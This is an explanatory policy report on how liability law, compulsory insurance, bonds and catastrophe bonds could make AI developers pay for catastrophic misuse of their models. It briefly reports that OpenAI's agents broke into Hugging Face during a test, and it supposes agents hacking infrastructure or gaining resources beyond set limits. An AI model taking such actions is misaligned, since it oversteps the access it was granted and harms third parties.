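The Trump administration relies on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. Bessent also said in September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). This policy assumes that existing law would make developers pay. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

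The White House's framework for federal AI policy is hard to reconcile with Bessent's position. It recommends that states should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* notes. Tort law is mostly state law, so a broad federal statute adopting this recommendation could block the suits that victims of a misuse catastrophe would bring.

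Several proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability, but none had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Wu (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026) describes the draft as covering harm caused by developers' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). That description fits an agent that hacks a power company at a criminal's request better than it fits a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

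In Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, Stanciuc reports that on September 30 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. Stanciuc also reports that a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. This resembles a negligence rule. Developers would find it harder to argue that they had no duty, but the two sides in a lawsuit could still dispute which limits were reasonable. The bill apparently would not cover biological weapons.

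The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer. If a model did exactly what an attacker asked, a developer might argue that the action was intended and therefore not covered. The outcome would depend on whether the final text defined "unintended" by the developer's intentions or the user's.

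New federal safety rules could also unintentionally reduce liability. Weil warns in the AXRP interview that judges sometimes interpret regulation as replacing tort claims, so he recommends a savings clause, which states that the claims survive. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Victims could lose more than they gained if courts interpreted the override as barring ordinary tort suits.

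California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit concerns the company's own agents, so the court will not have to decide whether a user's crime relieves a developer of liability. A ruling on which safeguards are reasonable could still help later victims prove that a developer breached its duty of care.

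The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State cases raise the issue of a user's crime more directly. But a shooting requires far less technical knowledge than a biological attack, so if the plaintiffs lose because the attackers did not need ChatGPT, victims of an engineered pathogen would not necessarily lose for the same reason.

### The European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It applies from December 9, 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that its maker was careless. A third party's role in the damage does not reduce the maker's liability, so an attacker's crime is a weaker defense than in the United States. The directive excludes free and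 open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover some openly released models. The EU has dropped a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers sue over the fault of developers and users, according to Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms*. Victims of misuse may find it hardest to prove a defect, because they would have to convince a court that a model is less safe than the public is entitled to expect if a determined attacker can get past its safeguards.

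## Mandatory liability insurance

A liability insurer pays the damages its customer owes, up to an agreed limit, in exchange for a premium. Insurance can make a customer careless, since someone else pays for the harm, but it can make a judgment-proof firm more careful. An uninsured developer ignores harm beyond what it could pay for. If the law makes the developer insure against that harm, it will pay a premium for the risk every year, whether or not an attack happens.

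### Why insurance would have to be compulsory

Suppose an insurer in the safeguard example could pay the full $10 trillion and charged a premium equal to the damages it expected to pay. The premium would be $10 billion a year for a developer without the safeguard and $5 billion for one with it. Spending $2 billion on the safeguard would reduce the premium by $5 billion, so even the developer with $1.5 trillion would buy it. It would also release only models that earned more than $7 billion a year, which is what a release costs society in expected damages and the safeguard combined.

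A developer in this position would not buy the policy voluntarily. It expects to pay $1.5 billion a year in damages if uninsured, but would pay $7 billion a year for the premium and the safeguard together if insured. Most of the difference would compensate victims it would otherwise leave unpaid. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that a risk-neutral party with fewer assets than the harm it might cause never gains by insuring voluntarily.

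American laws require insurance or proof of assets from drivers and companies that transport hazardous waste. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require liability insurance from AI companies too, as they do for nuclear power, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS.

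### When insurers can observe care

Shavell gives the example of a person who owns $100,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person's expected liability is $1,000. A policy that pays up to $500,000 costs $5,000. Reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves the person $100 in expected liability, and an insurer that can see the improvement will also take $500 off the premium.

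An insurer that cannot see the improvement charges the same premium however careful the customer is, so the $500 reward disappears. The policy also weakens the customer's remaining reasons to take care, because the insurer pays damages that the customer would otherwise have paid and the premium leaves the customer with less to lose. A customer with $100,000 who pays a $10,000 premium has only $90,000 at stake. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and generally weakens care if they cannot. In the second case, it may be better to bar anyone with too few assets from the activity.

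For a large AI developer, this weakening would depend on the size of the harm. Suppose the developer with $1.5 trillion has a $20 billion policy. A $10 trillion catastrophe would take everything it owned with or without the policy, so the policy would hardly reduce its reasons to prevent one. But the policy would cover all of a $10 billion hacking loss, so if the premium did not depend on care, preventing that loss would no longer save the developer money on damages. A badly designed mandate could therefore make developers less careful about ordinary crime without making them more careful about pandemics. A large deductible, the part of each loss the policyholder pays, would avoid this.

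Shavell also found that the best amount of compulsory coverage may be less than the full harm, because some people cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it is likely to do. This can happen when the activity earns income only later. An AI startup might be in this position, since hardly any young company could pay $10 billion a year in premiums before its model had customers.

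### How much insurers could pay

The largest insurance programs for a single company cover at most about $20 billion, the amount Trout used to test whether AI developers could pay a judgment. If the developer held a $20 billion policy in addition to its own assets, the safeguard would reduce the fair premium under strict liability from $20 million to $10 million a year. The developer with $1.5 trillion in assets already saves $750 million in expected liability by buying the safeguard. The policy would raise that saving to $760 million, still far below the safeguard's $2 billion cost.

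AI developers cannot currently get anything close to $20 billion of coverage. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI policies, which insurers sell mostly to businesses that use AI, cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's coverage, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity (money they are willing to risk on one kind of loss) for the companies that build the models. In established lines such as property insurance, a single large company can buy several billion dollars of coverage.

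The next table shows how much the safeguard would save the developer in premiums at different levels of coverage. The negligence figures assume that a careful developer owes nothing and that a negligent one cannot use the causation defense.

| Coverage | What the amount represents | Yearly premium saving, strict liability | Yearly premium saving, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Largest specialist AI policies | $25,000 | $50,000 |
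| $300 million | OpenAI's reported coverage | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $20 billion | Largest programs for any company | $10 million | $20 million |
| $500 billion | Enough to make the $1.5 trillion developer buy the safeguard under negligence | $250 million | $500 million |
| $1.1 trillion | Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | $550 million | $1.1 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | Enough to make the $1.5 trillion developer buy the safeguard under strict liability | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

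Even if American property and casualty insurers committed their entire surplus (what they own minus what they owe) to covering one developer, it would not be enough to make that developer buy the safeguard under strict liability. The surplus also has to support every policy they have sold on houses, cars and businesses, and an attack large enough to trigger the developer's policy would probably bring claims from many of those customers too.

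Insurers, like developers, can pay for harm only up to the value of their assets. An insurer that sold $10 trillion of coverage with $100 billion in assets would be judgment-proof and have the same reason as an underfunded developer to ignore most of the harm. It could offer a low premium because it would never pay most of the claims. An insurance mandate would therefore have to include a way to verify that the insurer could pay.

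A $20 billion policy would make more difference to a small company. A developer worth $5 billion would pay for a precaution against the $10 trillion catastrophe only if each dollar spent prevented at least $2,000 of expected harm. The policy would lower that threshold to $400, provided that the insurer cut the premium to match the reduced risk. For the developer worth $1.5 trillion, the threshold would fall only from $6.67 to $6.58.

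The policy would do somewhat more for compensation. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic held $131 billion before its public share sale. A $20 billion policy would have added about 15% to that, and a smaller percentage after the sale. Money from a liability policy generally goes to the people the company injured, but they would have to share the company's cash with its suppliers and other creditors.

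Real premiums would be higher than the expected payout, because the insurer has to keep money available for a claim. Suppose the insurer's investors wanted an extra 2% a year for putting $20 billion at risk. That would add $400 million a year to the developer's premium, which might discourage it from releasing a barely profitable model. But a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05% would leave most of this charge in place, because the insurer would still need $20 billion on hand.

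The insurer would also charge only for damages that a court might order. If victims had a 30% chance of winning, the $10 million saving would fall to $3 million. An article in Noema points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, or over a disaster that left no working courts. An insurer would never have to pay for such harms, so the premium would not reflect them.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

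In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that AI incidents could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company said that one insurer or even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

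Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much insurers could pay. It may matter most in court, where victims of an attack could cite it as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the misuse. They could also cite the company's warnings, reported by EconoTimes, that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail.

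Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright suit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers also reports that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. If a catastrophe triggered these indemnities, the parties they protect could compete with victims for the company's money.

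### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

A premium can reward the safeguard only if the insurer knows whether the developer has it and how well it works. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to fail at this because they failed at it in cybersecurity. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but most cyber insurers ended up basing premiums on a customer's revenue and industry instead of its security.

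Part of the problem was a lack of data. Companies did not report many attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large premium increases. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, because testing every customer's network would have required much more money and expertise. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

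A developer whose premium depended on its revenue would save nothing on insurance by buying a safeguard. This is close to the case in which Shavell found that compulsory insurance can do harm. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident in case plaintiffs obtain them, which would leave everyone knowing less about what went wrong.

Cyber insurers had claims to study, but insurers of AI catastrophes might have none. In the safeguard example, a catastrophe happens on average once in 1,000 years without the safeguard and once in 2,000 years with it, so a century of records would probably contain no catastrophe in either case. Insurers would have to judge the risk by other means, such as paying experts to try to get dangerous help from the model. These tests could show how often a filter fails, but insurers would find it much harder to tell whether the filter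 had cut the chance of an attack by half or by a tenth.

AI developers also change their products faster than insurers reprice their policies. Cyber insurers rely on past claims and sell 12-month policies, Tracey-Lee Kus of Aon told a conference in April 2026, according to Insurance Times. A developer can release several new models within a year. Unless the insurer had the right to examine each model before release and change the terms, the premium would reflect models the developer had already replaced.

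CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restricted access to them. Restricting access to a dangerous model is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also stops insurers from seeing what the model can do. A law could require developers to give insurers the same access they give trusted safety testers.

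CSIS draws a different lesson from cyber insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff do. It attributes much of the failure to the lack of any system for checking customers' security, and proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent organizations to check companies' safety claims. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require reports, audits and tests directly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but limits penalties to $1 million. Better reporting would help insurers as well as regulators. But if regulators could verify that a developer had a safeguard, they could require it instead of relying on lower premiums to make it worthwhile.

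### Trout's case for a specialized insurer

Trout also accepts that insurance often fails to reduce harm, and argues that it increases safety overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Those efforts can include inspecting companies, refusing to insure careless ones, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that harm third parties, because a company's own customers do little to make it prevent them.

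For AI, Trout recommends a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate. It would cover catastrophes instead of routine claims, require a large amount of coverage, and encourage a few major developers to buy it from one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Trout thinks a broad and shallow mandate would be worse, and does not expect the specialized insurer to form unless the government intervenes.

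The mandate would also ban pure captives. A captive is an insurer owned by the company it insures, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored setting one up. If the developer with $1.5 trillion put $20 billion into a captive that bought no outside coverage, it would still have only $1.5 trillion to lose. Victims might be able to reach the money more easily, but the developer would have no more reason to prevent a catastrophe.

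A single specialized insurer would avoid some of the problems in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff observe that insurers competing for a growing market are reluctant to spend heavily on technical expertise. An insurer with perhaps ten large customers could afford to employ people who understood those customers' models, and a developer that disliked its demands could not move to a more lenient competitor. Trout also finds that insurance works better when the developer is liable without proof of fault. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping its customer look careful, even if the customer's product is no safer.

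Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, and disclosed this in the article and in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff that LawAI published. The company did not fund the research. It could gain from a law requiring AI insurance, although the mutual Trout proposes would be a very different business from selling policies of up to $50 million.

Trout's proposal depends less on premiums than on the insurer's power to refuse coverage. Under a mandate, a developer without insurance could not legally operate. If an insurer demanded the safeguard, a developer that refused would therefore risk losing all its revenue, instead of paying a premium $10 million higher. Almost any large developer would spend $2 billion on the safeguard to avoid that.

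It is doubtful that the insurer would demand this, because with $20 billion at stake, the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million a year under strict liability. An ordinary insurer might demand the safeguard anyway, since it would not pay for it. A mutual would be less likely to, because the developers who own it would each have to spend $2 billion to save it $10 million per developer.

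The owners might have another reason to agree. Trout argues that a serious accident at one AI company would damage the whole industry's reputation, much as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. Suppose a catastrophe at one developer would take $1 trillion off the combined value of the others. The safeguard would then be worth $500 million a year to them, 50 times what the mutual itself would save. Under strict liability, the developer with $1.5 trillion would gain another $750 million, but the total would still not justify the safeguard. However, the risk to their own value could persuade the members to demand cheaper precautions from each other, and a mutual would give them a way to enforce those precautions.

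### What policies exclude

A mandate would achieve little if the policy did not pay after an attack. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, effective January 1, 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's accusation alone could remove coverage.

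Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The coverage most relevant to a misuse catastrophe also seems to have lasted longer than most. CSIS reproduces a survey of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight lines of business insurance, in which insurers excluded 90 of the 112 combinations. But bodily injury and physical damage caused by defective AI remained insurable under general and product liability policies.

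Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent AI," and Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is silent. Silent coverage might help victims after a first attack, but it gives developers no reason to prevent one because insurers have not charged for the risk. Insurers would also probably exclude AI when the policies came up for renewal.

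CSIS worries that this withdrawal will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. That is plausible for a small company whose customers demand proof of insurance, but less so for the largest developers, which have continued to release models without full coverage. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have instead considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

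Under a mandate, an insurer's refusal would stop a developer from operating. CSIS describes how the United States and Europe used the same power against Iran in 2012. Tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports, so cutting off insurance for Iranian oil made the country's exports plummet. A law that required $20 billion of coverage when insurers offered only $300 million would amount to a ban on frontier AI until someone supplied the rest.

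Policies that do cover AI may still exclude the kinds of attack that cause a catastrophe. A standard general liability policy excludes injury that the insured company expected or intended. This exclusion should not apply when a developer's carelessness helps a terrorist, because only the terrorist intended the harm. California's insurance code similarly bars coverage for a policyholder's own willful acts but not for its negligence. An insurer might argue that a developer that knew its filters did not work expected an attack, but knowing that misuse is possible is different from expecting it.

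Exclusions based on the type of event are more dangerous. Many bars' liability policies exclude assaults, and courts often apply the exclusion even when an injured customer sues the bar for careless security. An exclusion for harm "arising from" terrorism could remove coverage for a developer's negligence in the same way. War exclusions can also apply regardless of how careful the insured company was. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers exclude government-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. An AI policy that had these exclusions and also excluded terrorism would cover very few misuse catastrophes.

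Insurers and policyholders could spend years arguing over who was behind an attack. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, did about $1.4 billion of damage to the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusions did not apply, but by then Lloyd's of London had told its members to add clearer exclusions for many state-backed attacks to their cyber policies.

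Semafor suggests that AI insurance could develop like cyber insurance, whose insurers responded to heavy early losses by raising premiums, improving their models and narrowing coverage. Narrower coverage would help keep insurers solvent but defeat the purpose of a mandate. A law could instead forbid exclusions for terrorism, war and attacks on infrastructure, so that a developer's negligence remained covered whoever the attacker was. But insurers use those exclusions to keep their losses within what they can pay, so a ban would probably lead them to offer less coverage or charge more.

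## Bonds, reserves and catastrophe bonds

An insurance mandate is useful only up to the amount of coverage that insurers will sell. A government could instead require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets, put cash in a trust, or find a guarantor or investors to pay if it cannot. Under all four methods, victims bear any harm that exceeds the money available.

| Method | Who bears the loss, up to the required amount | Does the developer have more reason to take care? |
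|---|---|---|
| Minimum-asset rule | The developer's shareholders | Only if they put more money into the company |
| Cash reserve in a trust | The developer's shareholders | Hardly, if the cash was already the company's |
| Surety bond | The developer if it can repay the guarantor, otherwise the guarantor | Yes, if the price of the bond depends on care |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Only if the yearly payment to investors depends on care |

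### Minimum assets, reserves and guarantors

A minimum-asset rule bars companies worth less than a set amount from a risky activity. This removes the companies with the least to lose, but Shavell points out that it does not make those that already qualify any more careful. The best minimum is lower than the harm the activity could cause, because a company that could pay for almost all of that harm is already nearly as careful as it should be. Excluding it would prevent little harm and might stop a worthwhile activity.

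Suppose a law barred companies worth less than $2 trillion from releasing a frontier model. That is the level at which the safeguard becomes worth buying under negligence. At the valuations given earlier, Microsoft would qualify and OpenAI would not, while Anthropic's status could change from week to week with its share price. A company that fell short would have to stop releasing frontier models, merge with a richer company or sell new shares. Shavell cites a 1995 model by Pitchford in which owners respond to such a rule by investing more in the firm, which then takes more care. But a minimum based on share prices would do little for victims, because most of that value could vanish after an attack.

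A cash reserve in a trust would still be there after the share price fell, and suppliers could not claim it before victims did. But it adds little deterrence, because a developer that moves its own cash into a trust or a captive insurer has no more to lose than before. A reserve deters more when it stops owners from taking money out of a company, or when a rich parent has to fund one for a poor subsidiary.

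Locking up cash is also expensive. If investors expect a 10% yearly return and the trust earns 4%, a $20 billion reserve costs the developer $1.2 billion a year. A regulator could turn this cost into an incentive by requiring smaller reserves from safer companies. Suppose a developer had to hold $40 billion without the safeguard and $10 billion with it. Buying the safeguard would save $1.8 billion a year in financing costs and, under strict liability, $0.75 billion in expected damages. The total of $2.55 billion is more than the safeguard's $2 billion cost. The regulator would need a way to check that the safeguard worked, and a safer company's victims would have a smaller fund to collect from.

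With a surety bond, a guarantor pays if the company does not, then recovers the money from the company. If hackers did $10 billion of damage for which the developer was liable, an insurer would absorb the loss, but a guarantor would recover it from the developer. The developer therefore keeps its full incentive to prevent ordinary crime. After a $10 trillion catastrophe, however, the developer would be bankrupt and the guarantor would recover very little. The guarantor would therefore have to price the bond much as an insurer prices a policy, and a bond no larger than today's biggest policies would reward the developer for the safeguard as little as those policies do.

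### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

Texas provides some of the best evidence on whether bonds change behavior. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 law that in effect required every oil and gas producer in the state to post a bond. Before the law, companies with clean records could pay a $100 yearly fee instead, and most did. The state could claim the bond if a company went out of business and left pollution or unplugged wells, which can contaminate groundwater.

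An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), describes the bond terms. The bond was $2 per foot of well depth, which matched the state's estimate of plugging costs, or a flat sum such as $25,000 for up to ten wells. About 97% of bonded companies paid a guarantor instead of depositing their own assets. Guarantors typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond per year, but could charge more than 10% if a company had weak finances or a bad safety record. They could also demand collateral from risky companies, sometimes including assets outside the business.

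Each company had to comply when its yearly license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal dates, so companies could not choose when the rule began to apply to them. This let Boomhower compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of companies exited in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. In the 2015 version, the companies that exited had 42% more violations of water protection rules per well than those that stayed. The small companies that stayed reduced their production by about 5% once they needed a bond. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

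Environmental damage also fell. Before the rule, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells each month, compared with about 3 afterward, according to the online appendix. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by about 69%. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones.

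The evidence on damage is weaker than the evidence on exits, because it mostly compares the years before and after the law. Blowouts dropped in mid-2001, when the legislature had passed the law but nobody had to comply yet. Companies may have been improving their records to get a better price, or something else may have contributed. A national trend probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since blowouts in Texas fell by about 51% relative to neighboring Louisiana.

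### From thousands of drillers to a few AI developers

A bond requirement would probably push financially weak AI companies out of the market, as it did weak drillers. The requirement would matter most for small developers that publish their models' weights. A published model, like an unplugged well, can still cause harm after the company behind it closes, and a long-lasting bond could pay for that harm.

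Bonds are harder to use for the leading AI developers. These developers are far richer than the large Texas companies that the rule hardly affected, but they have as little money relative to the harm they might cause as the small Texas companies did. Texas bonds could be small because plugging a well costs only thousands of dollars, but a bond in the same proportion to a misuse catastrophe would be $10 trillion, which no guarantor could back.

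The fall in blowouts is more encouraging, because a bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than the bonds. If the rule caused the fall, guarantors reduced a large harm while risking little money of their own. But those guarantors could consult state records on thousands of companies, whereas a guarantor of AI developers would have a handful of customers and no past catastrophes to study. Collateral from outside the business would also be harder to get, because a listed company's shareholders are unlikely to pledge their personal savings, as the owner of a small drilling company can.

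Dangerous assets can also pass to owners who are less able to pay for harm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value companies, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. A developer could similarly sell an old model to a company with few assets, unless the law made the buyer post a bond too.

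States have also tended to set bonds too low. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 states, found that 11 of them required bonds too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. An analysis by ProPublica and Capital & Main, published in High Country News, found that the money set aside in 15 states would cover less than 2% of a projected $151.3 billion cleanup bill. If states set bonds too low for a cost they can estimate from experience, they may well set them too low for AI catastrophes, whose cost is much less certain.

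### Reti and Weil's catastrophe bond

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil 2026, AI Frontiers) proposes using catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors to cover losses from AI disasters. A developer sets up a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that holds the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for losses, and the investors cannot recover it from the developer. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, they get their money back. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

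Moving the loss to investors does not by itself make the developer more careful. Reti and Weil would therefore tie each developer's coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. They expect the index to build on the work of existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Reti may have a commercial interest in the idea. AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti* describes him as the head of Exona Lab, a startup that works on measuring AI risk.

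Reti and Weil think some developers might issue these bonds voluntarily to protect themselves from lawsuits, but also suggest that regulators could require the bonds. As with insurance, a judgment-proof developer would probably not issue them unless required to.

They assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Investors in catastrophe bonds demand more than their expected loss, especially when a risk is new, so Reti and Weil add four to six times the expected loss. The coupon is then

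2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million of cover if annual payments were 14% of the cover, or $500 million if they were 10%. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

At the initial size, the index could hardly influence a large developer. Even if a better score halved the coupon, a developer paying $10 million would save $5 million a year, while the safeguard costs $2 billion.

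### Scaling the bond to $1 trillion

At a coupon of 10% to 14%, $1 trillion of cover would cost $100 billion to $140 billion a year, about one and a half to two times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%, as the next table shows using the same markup of four to six times the expected loss.

| Expected yearly loss | Coupon | Yearly cost of $1 trillion of cover |
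|---|---|---|
| 2%, as Reti and Weil assume | 10% to 14% | $100 billion to $140 billion |
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $50 billion to $70 billion |
| 0.1%, as in the safeguard example without the safeguard | 0.5% to 0.7% | $5 billion to $7 billion |
| 0.05%, as in the safeguard example with the safeguard | 0.25% to 0.35% | $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion |

The 2% figure is more plausible for a small bond than for a huge one, because many incidents could cause $500 million of damage but far fewer could cause $1 trillion.

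With the probabilities in the safeguard example, the safeguard would cut the coupon by $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, so the developer would buy it. Under strict liability, the safeguard would cut the premium on a fairly priced insurance policy of the same size by only $0.5 billion. The bond produces a larger saving because investors charge several times the expected loss.

This advantage disappears if the markup does not shrink with the risk. Suppose investors wanted an extra 2% a year for tying up their money, however unlikely the disaster. The cover would cost about $21 billion a year with or without the safeguard, which would again save only $0.5 billion. Investors would also have to provide the full $1 trillion in advance, more than eight times the $118 billion that Anthropic's public and private share sales could together have raised.

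It is hard to know how likely investors would think a catastrophe is. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that bond investors, like insurers, estimate risk from past losses, and AI does not yet have that record. Reti and Weil reply that failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the terms or did not trust the index. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) treat catastrophe bonds as one possible source of money for the largest AI risks, alongside a mutual insurer and government support.

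### Deciding when the bond pays

Reti and Weil describe three kinds of conditions, called triggers, that release the money: a court awards damages against the developer, a measurable event occurs, or losses attributed to AI across the industry pass a set total.

A court award is the most accurate trigger but also the slowest. Catastrophe bonds typically last three to five years, and the dispute over Merck's insurance for the NotPetya attack took longer than that to reach an appeals court ruling. The special-purpose company would have to keep investors' money until the case ended. Victims would also have to win, despite the difficulty of establishing duty and causation, so the bond might never pay for an attack that nobody could trace to one model.

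A catastrophe bond can pay out faster if it has a parametric trigger, which means that a measurable event sets off payment. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a paper on insuring German windstorms, says that investors generally favor such triggers because they are transparent and reduce moral hazard. Wind speed closely tracks storm damage, but AI has no equivalent measure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives this as the reason no market in AI catastrophe bonds has formed, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match the losses insurers have covered. Reti and Weil's example of a trigger, an AI gaining access to resources above a set threshold, suits a model acting by itself better than one that answers an attacker's questions about a virus.

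A bond could pay when an official body confirmed that an engineered pathogen had killed a certain number of people. That would avoid a long dispute over which model had helped, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to reduce its risk. Suppose five developers contributed equally to the risk and one halved its share. The chance of a payout would fall by only 10%, so without an adjustment for each company's safety, the careful developer's coupon would fall by 10% instead of 50%. The industry-wide loss trigger has the same weakness. Reti and Weil would correct for it with the index, so the incentive would depend on the evaluators' scores rather than on what investors learned from payouts.

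They also suggest combining triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

### When AI shares fall too

Hurricanes and earthquakes have little effect on the stock market, so ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors who already own shares. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall at the same time as bondholders lost their money. Investors would therefore want a higher coupon. A pandemic could also hurt their other investments.

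Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This could work for a small bond, but someone has to take the other side of the bet and be able to pay after a crash. At $1 trillion, other investors would have to take on an enormous additional risk. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* describes a 2009 proposal by Barrieu and Loubergé for hybrid bonds that protect their buyers against a stock market crash. Whoever provided that protection would charge for it, and a developer that had to sell the bonds would pay through a higher coupon or another fee.

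## Liability that reaches shareholders and executives

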